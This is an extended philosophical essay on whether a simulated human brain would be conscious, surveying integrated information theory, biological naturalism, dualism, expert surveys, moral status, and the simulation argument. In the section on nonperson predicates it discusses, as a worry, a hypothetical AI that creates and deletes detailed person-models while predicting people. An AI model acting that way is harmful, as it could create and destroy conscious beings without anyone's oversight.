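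If a computation has to be carried out, then learning that Nora would say yes only tells us what would happen, not that anyone is in pain. But it is less clear here than it was with Bob and Carol that no computation has been carried out. During every cycle, the quantum state includes a part in which the switch is on and the program runs from beginning to end. Mitchison and Jozsa explain that on one interpretation of quantum mechanics, this part stops existing when the engineers measure the output and don't find a 1. On the many-worlds interpretation, it continues in another world, where the computer did run. If many-worlds and computational functionalism are both true, then somewhere there is a Nora whose knee hurts, and the low probability of her world doesn't obviously make it hurt any less. Even on the first interpretation, a functionalist has to decide whether a computation that existed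 only as part of a superposition, and only until the measurement, was enough for Nora to feel something.

Musser wonders whether preparing the computer already amounts to running it, which would mean that computation lies in the machine's structure and not in what it does. The experiment doesn't force that conclusion, but it does show that an unused capacity can have effects. If someone jammed the computer so that it could never output a 1, the switch would end up fully on, and the engineers would get a no instead of a yes. Maudlin's strips of metal make no such difference, because the arm moves along the troughs in the same way whether or not the frozen Klaras could start. His argument therefore still works against anyone who thinks that Olympia has a toothache, but it can't rest on a general rule that what a machine could have done never affects what happens.

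## What must be true if the simulated person is not conscious?

Integrated information theory, the most detailed scientific theory on which Nora feels nothing, holds that consciousness depends heavily on what a system could have done. Its defenders agree with Maudlin that performing the right computation isn't enough for consciousness, but for nearly the opposite reason. Maudlin thought that parts which do nothing can't affect what a system experiences. The neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch hold in *Consciousness* that a silent neuron contributes to experience just as a firing one does, as long as it could have fired. If a drug disabled a neuron that was going to stay silent anyway, the neuron would no longer contribute. People who reject the sufficiency premise therefore can't simply combine their arguments, because they disagree about what Nora lacks.

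### How integrated information theory measures consciousness

Tononi proposed integrated information theory in 2004. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, it requires "physical, not merely functional, integration". The theory starts with experience and works back to the kind of physical system that could have it. In *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025) list five features that they think every experience has. An experience exists for the person who has it, is specific, is a single whole, has definite limits, and has a structure. To illustrate that an experience is a single whole, Tononi and Koch note that someone who reads the word HONEYMOON doesn't have one experience of HONEY and a separate one of MOON.

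Each feature becomes a requirement on the physical system. To be conscious, a system must affect itself, and it must do so as a whole. To test this, researchers describe the system as a set of units that can be on or off. They put the units in every possible state and observe what follows to get the probability of each transition. Then they calculate how much of the system's effect on itself would disappear if they cut it in two.

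Kanai and Ma's two registers make a small example if the input stays at 0. At each step, *x* and *y* swap values, so (1, 0) always becomes (0, 1). If a coin toss replaces the signal from *x* to *y*, the probability of (0, 1) falls to ½, so the connection affects the pair's next state. If each register kept its own value instead, a cut between them would make no difference, and the pair would be two separate things.

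The theory's measure of this is φ*ₛ*, or system integrated information. It takes the cut that makes the least difference and considers the system's causes as well as its effects. A system therefore scores zero if one part drives the others but nothing ever affects that part in return. Among overlapping sets of units, only the one with the highest φ*ₛ* is conscious, and Marshall and colleagues call it a complex. They then look inside the complex for "distinctions", which are the causes and effects that groups of its units have within it, and for "relations", which are overlaps among these. Each distinction has a value φ*d* and each relation a value φ*r*, which measure how far it is irreducible to its parts. The amount of consciousness is the total:

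Φ = Σφ*d* + Σφ*r*

What the experience is like depends on the form of the whole structure, so feeling a pain differs from seeing a patch of red because the two experiences have different structures.

Tononi and Koch note that the cerebellum contains 69 billion of our 86 billion neurons, yet people who lose nearly all of it don't report any loss of consciousness. The cerebellum consists of small modules that work largely independently, whereas the parts of the cerebral cortex interact a great deal. Tononi and Koch also cite a test in which researchers send a magnetic pulse into the cortex and record the response. The response is widespread and varied in people who are awake, but stays local or becomes uniform in deep sleep or under anaesthesia.

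A computational functionalist would expect these results too. The cerebellum computes something different from the cortex, and an anaesthetic changes what the brain computes as well as how its parts interact. An experiment would favour integrated information theory only if it removed the integration without changing the computation, and nobody has done such an experiment on a person.

### Four gates and a computer

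Tononi and Koch conclude that a digital computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain would experience "next to nothing". Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, worked this out for systems small enough to analyse. *Only what exists can cause* (2022), a paper on free will from the same school, reports that the simulated system, PQRS, has four logic gates and the computer that simulates it has 117. The computer keeps its program in memory, so loading a different program lets it simulate another system.

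The computer does everything that PQRS does, but the two score very differently under the theory. The four gates of PQRS form a single complex with many distinctions and relations, while the computer as a whole has a φ of zero. Some of the computer's parts, such as the clock and the memory registers, have a little integrated information, but their structures are trivial and would be the same whatever system the computer was simulating. Findlay and colleagues add that the result doesn't depend on what the simulated system does. If this carries over to Nora's machine, parts of it may have faint experiences, but none about a knee.

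This calculation shows what the theory implies, but it doesn't test whether the theory is true, because four gates can't report their experiences, if they have any.

A functionalist will object that Findlay and colleagues should have grouped the computer's gates so that one group stood for P, another for Q, and so on. The theory allows large units, since a neuron is made of many molecules. But Marshall and colleagues require each large unit to have integrated cause-and-effect power of its own, because they think a whole can't be unified if its components aren't. In an ordinary computer, the number for one of Nora's neurons, the pointer that keeps track of it and the circuits that update it needn't form a unit of this kind. The requirement fits the rest of the theory, but someone who thinks only organisation matters has been given no independent reason to accept it.

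### The same program in another machine

On this theory, Nora could be conscious in a machine made of silicon. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) says that an artificial silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense as we are if its causal structure were very similar to a natural brain's. The engineers could build such a machine by giving every neuron its own circuit, as Beisbart suggested. *The Problem with Phi*, a critique of the theory, points out that the theory treats brain-like electronics differently from a brain emulation on an ordinary computer. If the engineers moved Nora from the first kind of machine to the second overnight, her experience would end, but she would still say in the morning that she had slept badly because of her knee.

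Chalmers argued that replacing a single neuron can't eliminate a whole field of experience, but defenders of integrated information theory accept sudden changes. Tononi and Koch predict that if someone gradually weakened the 200 million fibres between the two halves of a brain, at some point a minimal further change would turn one mind into two. A mind could presumably also disappear abruptly when its complex breaks up. This gives them an answer to the fading qualia argument, but it means that enormous differences in experience can depend on tiny physical ones. In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, Shanahan (2015) uses variations on neuron replacement to challenge the theory's conclusion about computers. He also finds a tension in its treatment of self-knowledge, but he doesn't reject the theory outright or defend functionalism. He thinks we should wait until human-level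 artificial intelligence exists before deciding whether to call it conscious.

The theory also implies that a simple two-dimensional grid can be conscious although a line of the same elements can't. Aaronson discusses this implication in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, and Tononi accepts it. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* adds that a system which has settled into one state and does nothing more may still have an experience, perhaps of "pure presence". We would therefore have to believe that an idle grid may feel something, while a simulated woman who complains about the stairs does not. Overwhelming evidence for the theory could justify believing this, but the existing evidence comes from human brains, and computational functionalists can explain the same findings.

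### Does consciousness need a living body?

Most biological naturalists wouldn't consider a brain-like circuit enough for consciousness. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He doesn't think life has to be based on carbon, and he rejects any appeal to a special life force.

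He argues in part that experience may depend on something brains do that isn't computation. In a digital computation, the order of the steps matters, but how long they take doesn't. Brains also have continuously varying electromagnetic fields, chemicals that diffuse freely between cells, and finely timed activity. Suppose the engineers slow Nora's machine until one second of her life takes an hour. Every step still happens in the right order, and she notices nothing. But if experience depends on real durations, hers may have changed or stopped.

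The engineers could solve that problem by running her at normal speed. Changing the speed wouldn't help with functions that necessarily involve certain materials. Seth's examples are digestion, blood circulation and metabolism. Simulated digestion doesn't break down food. If experience also requires certain materials, no program will be enough to produce it.

Seth also has a positive reason for putting experience on the list. He thinks the brain constantly predicts the signals it receives and corrects its predictions. Many of these signals come from inside the body, and the brain predicts them to keep variables such as blood pressure within safe limits. On his view, emotions and the basic feeling of being a self arise from this regulation. The regulation extends down to single cells, which continually rebuild the materials they are made of, and a living thing that stops doing this falls apart.

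Nora's simulated brain regulates her simulated body, but this does not keep the computer running. If she stops eating, the computer simulates her starving and keeps running. If someone unplugs it, the simulation stops no matter how well she has eaten. Nora differs from us in this way, but it is less clear why the difference should decide whether her knee hurts. The argument from prediction gives us a reason to think that a mind needs a body to look after, and Nora has one in the simulation. A further argument is needed to show that the body must be physically at risk, and a functionalist can accept everything Seth says about regulation without accepting that claim.

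Seth thinks a conscious machine is unlikely on current trajectories, but more plausible as machines become more brain-like or life-like. He doesn't claim to have shown that one is impossible.

Godfrey-Smith puts less weight on staying alive and more on the brain's electrical oscillations, the rhythms that electrodes on the scalp can pick up. His version of the idea draws on Bruno van Swinderen's research on flies. He calls it "the bet I would make" and accepts that the details may be wrong. He also thinks that substrate independence comes in degrees, and that there isn't much of it. A conscious machine wouldn't have to be made of cells, but it would need to produce a version of the rhythms themselves in some other material, with the right relations between its parts. Rapidly writing numbers into memory addresses doesn't do that. So on his view Nora might feel something if her program ran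 on hardware with its own large-scale electrical rhythms, and her chances would be better the more closely those rhythms worked like a brain's.

Block's position is less clear. Saad (2024), in *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, cites his work up to 2023 in connection with biological reductionism, the view that experiences are biological states. Saad also observes that people sympathetic to this view, including Block, occasionally concede that a non-biological system could be conscious. In a 2002 article on what he called the harder problem of consciousness, Block argued that we have no idea what evidence could settle whether a being with a psychology like ours but a different physical make-up is conscious. Someone who agrees can think that human pain is a state of neurons and leave open whether a silicon system could feel pain too. They can then reject the sufficiency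 premise, because Nora's computation no longer guarantees that she feels anything, while leaving open whether she does.

### Which biological fact would settle it?

Suppose neuroscientists found a neural state that occurs in people exactly when they are conscious. Saad points out that this wouldn't tell us whether a machine could be conscious. Whenever people are in the neural state, they may also be in a certain functional state, and a machine could be in that functional state too. Or a machine might be conscious because of some state of silicon that no human can be in.

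Saad therefore looks for a single claim about biology on which the question about machines would depend. He proposes the *biological requirement*, the claim that by the laws of nature nothing can have an experience without having some biological state. This claim is deliberately weak and doesn't require that experiences be biological states, or that any biological state be enough for one. It also follows from mixed theories, such as a version of global workspace theory on which information becomes conscious only when *neurons* make it widely available.

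If the requirement is true and simulated cells don't count as biological, Nora isn't conscious. But that wouldn't necessarily refute computational functionalism. Saad notes that the requirement also follows from a view like Cao's, on which only living material can perform the functions that experience depends on, and that view is compatible with the sufficiency premise.

Saad doesn't argue that the biological requirement is true, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish it by studying people, because every conscious being we know of is alive and also has a nervous system with a certain organisation. Living tissue that lacks this organisation doesn't help Nora's critics much. The cerebellum is as alive as the cortex, and its neurons have metabolism and moving ions. If it contributes nothing to experience, those properties aren't enough, and something about how the cells work together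 has to make the difference. A biological naturalist can accept this and say that consciousness needs both life and the right organisation, but she then has to explain what life adds once the organisation is in place. Seth answers that it adds a body that has to keep itself in existence, and Godfrey-Smith answers that it adds the rhythms. Neither has a case in which the organisation is present, the proposed addition is missing, and we know independently that nobody feels anything.

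### Taking part in the arrow of time

Aaronson suggests a requirement for consciousness that would exclude Nora and does not refer to cells. He thinks the idea deserves a hearing but is not convinced of it. Under this requirement, a conscious system must not only compute but also continually and irreversibly amplify microscopic events into large, lasting records. Physicists call this process decoherence. A quantum superposition breaks down, for all practical purposes, when information about it leaks into the surroundings, and Aaronson requires the leak to be permanent.

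That can't be the whole condition, because a Geiger counter also turns microscopic events into clicks. Aaronson says the difference is that a Geiger counter has a "clean digital abstraction layer", a large-scale description that an outsider can obtain without destroying the system and then use to predict what it will do. The description treats quantum events as random noise with known statistics. Nora's computer has such a layer too, its 0s and 1s. Connecting it to a quantum random-number generator wouldn't change this, because the generator would only add more noise of a known kind.

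Nobody knows whether a brain has such a layer. Its behaviour might depend on details inside neurons that nobody could read without damaging the brain. Under quantum mechanics, an unknown quantum state also can't be copied exactly. If brains lack the layer, Nora differs from us physically in a way that doesn't depend on what she or we are made of. A machine made of any material could meet the condition if its behaviour depended on such uncopyable details, but it would then be doing more than running Nora's program.

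Aaronson admits that he has no convincing argument from first principles for this condition. He recommends it because it would resolve so many puzzles. If it holds, lookup tables and Boltzmann brains wouldn't be conscious. If a computer ran Nora's program three times to guard against errors and took a majority vote, we wouldn't have to ask whether there were three of her. The program that runs only in part of a quantum superposition wouldn't be conscious either, because the engineers have to protect it from decoherence for the method to work.

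Aaronson's former student Andy Drucker raised another puzzle. Cryptographers can compute on encrypted data without ever decrypting it, so engineers could run an encrypted brain simulation and hide the only key in another galaxy. Anyone nearby would see the computer turn one meaningless string into another. A computational functionalist has to say whether the simulated person feels pain. Aaronson's condition makes the case less pressing, because microscopic events in the machine aren't encrypted, and a simulation that depended on amplifying them would leak information.

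Removing puzzles counts in the condition's favor, but a false condition could remove them too, and this one has awkward consequences. Aaronson imagines tiny robots that scan people's brains and produce copies that predict those people very accurately. If that became routine, it would show that brains have a clean digital layer, and the condition would imply that none of us is conscious. The sensible response would be to abandon the condition, and Aaronson says much the same about a different objection from cosmology. He also accepts that we might have to look billions of years ahead to be certain that a process was irreversible. Whether your headache meets the condition today could then depend on whether anything ever undoes its effects.

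He anticipates the complaint that his view would let us torture a machine that was begging for its life. He replies that one can restore a classical program from a backup, or rewind it and erase what happened, so it is unclear what killing it would mean. This is a good point about killing but is less persuasive about pain, because erasing every trace of a headache afterwards doesn't obviously show that it never hurt.

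### Dualists on both sides

Dualism doesn't rule out conscious machines, though people who can't believe that a machine has experiences sometimes suppose that they have to be dualists, or that dualism would prove them right. Chalmers, for example, rejects materialism because he thinks experience is something over and above the physical facts. But he also thinks laws of nature tie experience to functional organisation, so on his view a machine with Nora's organisation would have her experiences.

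Saad describes a biological dualist, who agrees with Chalmers that experience isn't physical but thinks the laws tie it to living tissue. Materialists also disagree about which things have experiences. Some identify pain with a state of neurons, and others with a functional state that a computer could share.

Belief in an immaterial soul also leaves the question open, because we would still need to know which physical systems have souls. Saad mentions the possibility that anything with the right functional organisation has one, whether it is a brain or a computer. He also cites the philosopher Brian Cutter's argument that if human-level artificial intelligence exists and substance dualism is true, we should think it at least moderately likely that the machines have souls. Someone who believes that God gives souls only to human beings can deny on that basis that Nora has one, but dualism alone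 does not rule it out.

### What philosophers and other experts believe

David Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries, to take the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, and 1,785 took part, though not all of them answered every question. On consciousness, 33 per cent accepted or leaned towards functionalism, 22 per cent dualism, 13 per cent the identity theory and 8 per cent panpsychism. These figures don't show how many would think that Nora is conscious, because the functionalists may not all be computational functionalists and some of the dualists may agree with Chalmers about machines.

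Another question was "for which groups are some members conscious?" For future AI systems, 39 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that some will be, and 27 per cent rejected it or leaned against it. About 3 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that some AI systems of 2020 were conscious. The question about future systems is closer to Nora's case, although a future AI system needn't have anything like a human brain.

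A third question asked whether someone whose brain is replaced by a digital emulation survives or dies. About 54 per cent chose death and 27 per cent survival. A philosopher who chose death could still believe that the emulation is conscious but is a different person, so the 54 per cent is not necessarily a majority against conscious simulations. This complication arises with Simone's upload but not with Nora, so Nora would make a better survey question.

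In early 2025, Lucius Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people about "digital minds", which they defined as computer systems with the capacity for subjective experience. The respondents included digital minds researchers, philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters. The median respondent gave a 90 per cent probability that such minds are possible in principle. This group was far more confident than the PhilPapers respondents, but the sample was small, and people who think digital minds are impossible seldom study them.

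### A woman who is wrong about everything she feels

On any of these theories, Nora regularly and sincerely reports experiences that she doesn't have. She has compared headaches with her friends, wondered whether they see red as she does, and perhaps written a book arguing that no physical theory could explain the taste of coffee. She has had none of these experiences, even though the process that leads her to talk and write about them has the same organisation as the one that leads us to talk and write about ours.

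One of several answers from Nora's critics is that behaviour can mislead us. Tononi and Koch point out in *Consciousness* that people may walk and talk in their sleep, though it is doubtful that they experience anything. But sleepwalkers don't behave like people who are awake, and something in their brains explains the difference. Nora can take a normal part in any conversation, and nothing in her organisation is out of order.

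Seth explains why we might be too ready to believe Nora. We think of language as the mark of a mind like ours, and we project feelings onto things that talk. He prefers to say that a chatbot "confabulates" because "hallucinates" suggests that it has perceptions. This is a reason to distrust our first impression of any machine that talks, but it has less force in Nora's case, because nobody trained her program to sound human and she talks about pain only because of what happens in her simulated nerves.

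A better answer is that nobody is being fooled. Joe, halfway through having his neurons replaced, was a strange case because he was conscious but mistaken about his own experience. If Nora has no experience at all, there may be no one there to be mistaken. Her critics can add that the concept of pain requires having felt something, so her supposed beliefs about pain are only states that produce the word. The critics then don't have to call her deluded, but they do have to say which of her other beliefs are real. She seems to believe that the stairs are steep, and this state works in the same way as the one about her knee. If only the state about the stairs is a belief, they need a reason beyond her lack of experience. If neither is a belief, they are denying that she has a mind at all, and most of the arguments above concerned only feeling.

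Integrated information theory has its own version of this problem. Marshall and colleagues start from the claim that consciousness exists, which each of us is supposed to find immediate and irrefutable. If Nora were a neuroscientist, she would find it irrefutable too. She would list the same five features of experience and derive the same requirements from them. She could then test simulated brains against those requirements by setting simulated neurons to different states and recording what followed. The results would match those from real brains, so she would calculate a high Φ for a brain like hers and conclude that she was conscious. She might also publish a proof that computers are not conscious, even though she was being simulated on one.

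The theory's defenders can reply that Nora has measured the wrong thing, because their theory implies that only the hardware counts, and she has no access to it. But we can't check whether our own physics runs on hardware either. To trust the Φ of our own brains, we would have to know that they aren't simulated. A defender will say that we do know this, because we are conscious, but Nora would say the same of herself.

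## What follows if the simulated person is conscious?

If Nora is conscious, the engineers brought someone into existence when they started the program, and she can suffer. In *Reality+*, Chalmers describes an intelligence agency that wants to know how humans react to torture. It creates simulated people with fully functioning simulated brains and puts them through simulated torture. He says a natural reaction is that this would be horrific if the simulated people suffered and perhaps acceptable if they felt nothing.

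If computational functionalism is true, the agency can't easily get its results without the suffering. The simulation is informative because the simulated brains go through the same states as a victim's brain, and on this view those states make torture hurt. A cruder model that only predicted what victims say might hurt nobody, but the agency would also learn less from it. A biological naturalist sees no such conflict and could let the agency go ahead, but she would be permitting torture if she is wrong.

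### What the engineers would owe Nora

A being has moral status if we have to take its welfare into account when we decide what to do. In the Future of Life Institute's interview *David Chalmers on Reality+* (2022), Chalmers says that simulated people who are conscious like us matter morally as we do, and that nobody should kill them for convenience or indiscriminately create them and turn them off. He adds that intelligence or planning might carry some moral weight even without consciousness, though he would save a conscious being before an equivalent unconscious one. So Nora might matter morally a little even if she isn't conscious.

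Removing Nora's capacity for pain might not let the engineers avoid the problem. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers argues that a being needs consciousness to have moral status, but not the capacity for pleasure or suffering. 80,000 Hours' *David Chalmers on the nature and ethics of consciousness* presents his example of the Vulcans, who see, hear and reflect on the world but can't feel pleasure or pain. If he is right that such beings matter, Nora would still matter if she couldn't feel pain.

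Nora never agreed to exist, but neither did anyone else, so her lack of consent doesn't by itself make it wrong to run her. But the engineers have far more control over her life than parents have over a child's, and they can use her for experiments. Sentience Institute's *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* suggests that simulated testing could sometimes be ethically better than ordinary testing, for example by enabling participants to consent. Simone could at least say before her scan which experiments she would accept, although only her copy would feel the results. Nora has no original to ask beforehand, so the engineers can only ask her once she is running. They could also write a willingness to take part into ready-made Nora's starting state, but then her consent would be invalid because they would have created it themselves.

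### A test that may err in only one direction

People might also create someone like Nora by accident. In *Nonperson Predicates*, Yudkowsky worries about an AI that tries to predict what the people around it will do. Its most accurate models of them may be so detailed that they are people too. The AI may also try millions or trillions of such models and delete each one that is wrong. A wrong model of Simone, with a different childhood and different opinions, would have no original, because the woman it describes never lived. The AI would delete it for not matching Simone, even if it were conscious.

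Yudkowsky therefore wants a test that an AI could apply to a program before running it. The test returns 0 for "definitely not a person" and 1 for "don't know". It must return 1 for every program that is a person, but it may return either answer for a program that isn't.

If the test returns 1 for a harmless program, the AI only has to do without a useful model, but if it returns 0 for a person, the AI may create and destroy her without anyone objecting. Accepting the first kind of mistake to avoid the second also makes the test easier to design, because nobody has to know exactly what consciousness is. Computer scientists do something similar with programs that might run for ever. No general method can tell for every program whether it will stop, but a program with a finite list of steps and no loops always will. A checker that approves only such programs, and returns "don't know" for all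 the others, never approves one that runs for ever.

Several tests can be used together, since a program is safe if any reliable test returns 0. But if even one test is unreliable, it could wrongly classify a program that contains a person as safe.

A test that always returns "don't know" never wrongly clears a person, but it is useless. One that clears only very small programs would clear the odd-or-even circuit but no detailed model of a human being. Yudkowsky admits that he has no test that isn't trivial. According to a passage quoted by butnaru, a forum user, the test is difficult to devise because it must also clear some complex programs, including acceptable models of human beings. butnaru adds that the test must not run the program to see how it behaves, since this could create the person it was meant to protect.

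A reader of Yudkowsky's essay asks why we can't leave the problem to the AI. The reply in the discussion is that the AI would then have to understand consciousness without simulating anything conscious in the process. We also can't just adopt a theory and apply it. A defender of integrated information theory could conclude that no program running on an ordinary computer is conscious, including Nora's, but a test based on the theory would be safe only if the theory were certainly true. Until someone settles whether it is, a safe test has to return "don't know" for Nora, which doesn't imply that she is a person.

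### Two machines running one program

Suppose the engineers run Nora on two machines, starting both in the same state and giving both the same inputs. The two runs are identical, and her knee starts to hurt in both. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether such a case involves two experiences that feel the same or only one. He calls the first answer Duplication and the second Unification. He sets aside the question of how many people there are, because one person might have two such experiences, or two people might share one.

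Bostrom defends Duplication. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world, and so could not be wrong for adding pain. The universe may be infinite, in which case every possible state of a human brain probably occurs somewhere by chance. Unification would then imply that nobody can cause any pain, since every pain already exists. Unification would also mean that your brain could start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it entered a state that no other brain had ever been in, and stop two minutes later.

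He also argues that Unification would undermine science. If the radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of 2.7 K, then in an infinite universe some people will measure 3.1 K because something misleads them, but far more will measure 2.7 K. Our getting 2.7 K is therefore evidence that it is the true value. But if Unification is true, people with identical experiences share a single experience. The mistaken results may then be just as common as the correct ones, and our measurement would not be evidence for 2.7 K.

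The only explicit opinion Bostrom found in the literature was that of the philosopher Arnold Zuboff, who favoured Unification. Zuboff imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving the same signals. Surgeons swap small parts between them until the brains have changed places. If you are one of the brains, you end up on the other side without crossing the table at any particular moment. Zuboff concluded that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about which person is which, and that at every moment there are still two brains, each with its own experience.

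If Bostrom is right, running Nora twice produces twice as much pain as running her once, whether on two machines at once or on Monday and again on Tuesday.

### Joining the machines

Bostrom also describes how to split one computer into two, wire by wire. In reverse, his steps show how the engineers could turn their two machines, one red and one blue, into one:

1. They connect both machines to the same keyboard and screen.
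2. They lay each red wire beside the matching blue wire, with a sheet of insulation between them.
3. They remove the sheets one at a time, so that each pair of wires becomes one thicker wire. They do the same with the memory registers and logic gates. No current crosses between the two halves, because both always carry the same signal.

At the end there is one computer with thick wires, and surely one stream of experience. Moving the wires closer together shouldn't change the number of experiences, so the number must change when the sheets come out.

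Joining the circuits changes how the halves would respond to a disturbance. Suppose two separate odd-or-even circuits both receive 1, 0, 1, 1. After the second digit, both are in ODD. If someone switches the blue circuit to EVEN at that point, it goes to ODD and then EVEN, while the red one goes to EVEN and then ODD. Once the engineers have joined the circuits, nobody can change the state of one without changing the other.

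Halfway through, only some parts of the machines are joined. Bostrom thinks that separate copies of a single logic gate make no difference, because a gate is far too simple to have experiences. But if a large enough section stays separate for long enough, it may produce a second copy of *part* of Nora's experience. This depends on whether the section would produce any experience on its own.

The engineers could also join all the parts at once, using unreliable devices that let a signal cross with probability *P*. If *P* is 0, there are two computers, and if *P* is 1, there is one. If *P* is in between, the devices might happen to block every signal throughout a run, even though they could easily have let some through. Bostrom suggests there might then be a fractional number of experiences, such as 1.78.

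Bostrom gets a similar result with one machine made of unreliable parts. Suppose each gate has a 99 per cent chance of giving the right output. The chance that a thousand operations all go right is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000, so a full run of Nora without errors would be extremely unlikely. But if it happened, he thinks there might be less than one whole experience. The pain would feel no weaker, but there would be less of it, in the sense that there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people have identical headaches.

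This gives critics of the fading qualia argument another reply. As chips replace Joe's neurons, the amount of his experience might shrink while its quality stayed the same, so he wouldn't be wrong about how bright the uniforms looked. But it isn't clear why the amount would shrink if the chips are as reliable as the neurons. Bostrom says this possibility weakens Chalmers's argument, but he doesn't claim that Chalmers's principle is false.

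The joined machines also raise Maudlin's problem again. He held that experience depends only on what actually happens. No current crosses between the wires with or without the insulation, so on his view the insulation should make no difference to experience. A functionalist can answer that the insulation gives each half its own capacity to respond, so there are two computations instead of one. This is consistent with what she can say about the idle clamp, which left the neurons' capacities unchanged. But she has to accept that the engineers can double the amount of pain by sliding sheets of plastic into a computer.

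### Could two machines make three minds?

*Functionalism and the Number of Minds*, by the philosopher Alexander Pruss, argues that functionalists can't even count the separate machines correctly. Call them *A* and *A\**. Pruss pairs each part of *A* with the matching part of *A\** and treats the pair as a single part of a larger system, *A\*\**. A pair is in state *s* when both its members are in *s*, and counts as broken if they ever differ. His argument then runs:

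1. Any system with the same functional organisation as a mind is a mind.
2. *A* and *A\** are minds.
3. *A\*\** has the same functional organisation as each of them.
4. *A\*\** isn't identical to either of them.

Therefore, there are at least three minds.

Pruss thinks there are obviously two, so he rejects the first premise. One might object that *A\*\** isn't one system, because its halves aren't connected. Pruss replies that we can tie their inputs together, and their outputs too. If someone connected your eyes and muscles to another person's so that you both always saw and did the same things, this wouldn't create a third person.

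The functionalist could instead say that the machines share a single mind. But *A* and *A\** might diverge tomorrow, and there would then be two minds. They couldn't both be the same mind as the one that exists today, because then they would be the same mind as each other.

Pruss builds a similar case from a single electronic mind. He doubles every chip and every wire, colours one of each pair red and the other blue, then cuts the connections between red and blue parts. No cut affects what the machine does, so a functionalist who trusts the replacement arguments should say that the whole machine is still a mind. But by the end there are also two smaller minds inside it.

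Pruss's argument assumes that the parts are deterministic. If a part fires at random half the time, two independent copies of it will disagree half the time, so the pair will soon break even though neither copy is broken. He admits that he can't yet extend the argument to such systems. This limitation doesn't matter for Nora if her program is deterministic.

A better answer is that we shouldn't count a system as a further mind if it consists of two parts that each perform the whole computation without help from the other. This rule gives two minds when the machines are separate and one when the engineers have fully joined them. Pruss would object that a functionalist shouldn't care what is inside each part, but anyone who distinguishes the full run from the lookup table already cares how a system produces its outputs. The functionalist's rule is no more arbitrary than integrated information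 theory's rule for overlapping systems, though it leaves unclear exactly when two minds become one.

### Are characters in novels people?

If a simulation doesn't have to match an original to be conscious, a much cruder model than Nora might be enough. The forum post *Mental Models Of People Can Be People* claims that novelists already create people in their heads.

The post's author used to write fiction by keeping track of a character's personality, emotions and beliefs, then letting the character's behaviour come to mind. The author looks for something that all conscious beings have and these characters lack. Characters have few sensations, but a human being who lost every sense and received information about the world in some other way would still be a person. They skip the time between scenes, but so could a simulated human being. They may behave unrealistically, but so might conscious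 aliens. The author finds nothing that characters lack, concludes that some of them are probably people and that abandoning one for ever is a form of murder, and no longer creates them.

Each of these comparisons starts with a being that everyone in the discussion accepts as conscious, then removes something. This shows that consciousness doesn't require the missing feature, but not that what remains in the novelist's head is enough for it. A person who can't see or hear still has a whole brain, while the character has only the novelist's sketch of a personality, so the comparisons provide little evidence about whether the character is conscious.

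A commenter objects that there is only one stream of consciousness, the novelist's. To imagine what a character feels, the commenter has to stop paying attention to other things and feel it. A second person would sometimes mishear, get distracted or refuse to talk, and would have new thoughts while nobody was imagining her. The commenter's characters do none of this. They are like memories and personalities stored on hard drives in the backpack of a robot that can run only one at a time.

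The author replies that if a conscious AI simulated you in its thoughts, you would still be a person. One mind can also contain another without feeling what it feels. Suppose a drug improved your memory so much that you could simulate someone molecule by molecule in your head. She might be in agony while you felt no pain, just as the man in Searle's Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese.

This reply shows that one brain could contain two minds, but not that a novelist's brain does. A human brain doesn't have the capacity to simulate another brain neuron by neuron while still running itself. So the novelist either uses her own ability to feel to imagine the character's pain, in which case the feeling is hers, or keeps track of the pain with a much simpler model. That model could be conscious only if consciousness required very little detail. Nobody has ruled this out, because functionalists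 haven't agreed on the right level of detail. But the argument for Nora concerns a simulation of a whole human brain, so people who think she is conscious can still doubt that a novelist's character suffers.

### Are we simulated too?

If Nora is conscious, we can't use our own consciousness to prove that we aren't pure sims. This removes one objection to Bostrom's well-known 2003 argument. According to *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, he concludes that at least one of three things is true: humans will very probably die out before they can run detailed simulations of their own history, civilisations that can run such simulations will almost never run many, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation.

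To reach the third option, one needs several premises:

1. Pure sims can have experiences like ours.
2. Some civilisations survive long enough to be able to run huge numbers of them.
3. Enough of these civilisations choose to do so that conscious sims greatly outnumber unsimulated people.
4. Nothing in our experience shows that we aren't among the sims.
5. If most beings with experiences like ours are sims and we can't tell which we are, we should think that we are probably sims.

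Nora's case supports only the first premise. If there were 999 conscious sims for every unsimulated person, the fifth premise would put the probability that we are sims at 99.9 per cent. But if all the sims lived under a green sky, we could tell from our own sky that we weren't sims.

How many conscious simulated people there could be also depends on what kind of machine can support consciousness. Godfrey-Smith (2023) argues that any setup with living brains would be expensive, so simulated people could be numerous only if they were pure sims, with no living brain involved. If each pure sim needed a separate circuit for every neuron, that might limit their numbers too.

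In the Future of Life Institute interview, Chalmers gives a probability of at least 50 per cent that conscious, humanlike simulations are possible, and about the same probability that, if they are possible, many will exist. Multiplying the two gives a probability of roughly 25 per cent that we are sims. Replacing his first figure with Godfrey-Smith's ten per cent lowers the result to five per cent.

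*The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* argues that advanced civilisations would refuse to create conscious sims. Sims might create sims of their own, and so on, but every level would draw on the finite power of the same computer. One simulation too many could crash that computer and end every simulation running on it. A civilisation that can't rule out being simulated therefore has a selfish reason not to create sims. But if nearly every civilisation reasons this way, there will be few sims, so each civilisation can be more confident that it isn't simulated and has less to fear from creating some. The paper acknowledges that the philosopher Preston Greene has discussed this kind of instability. Civilisations might also refuse on moral grounds, for the same reasons that the engineers should hesitate to run Nora.

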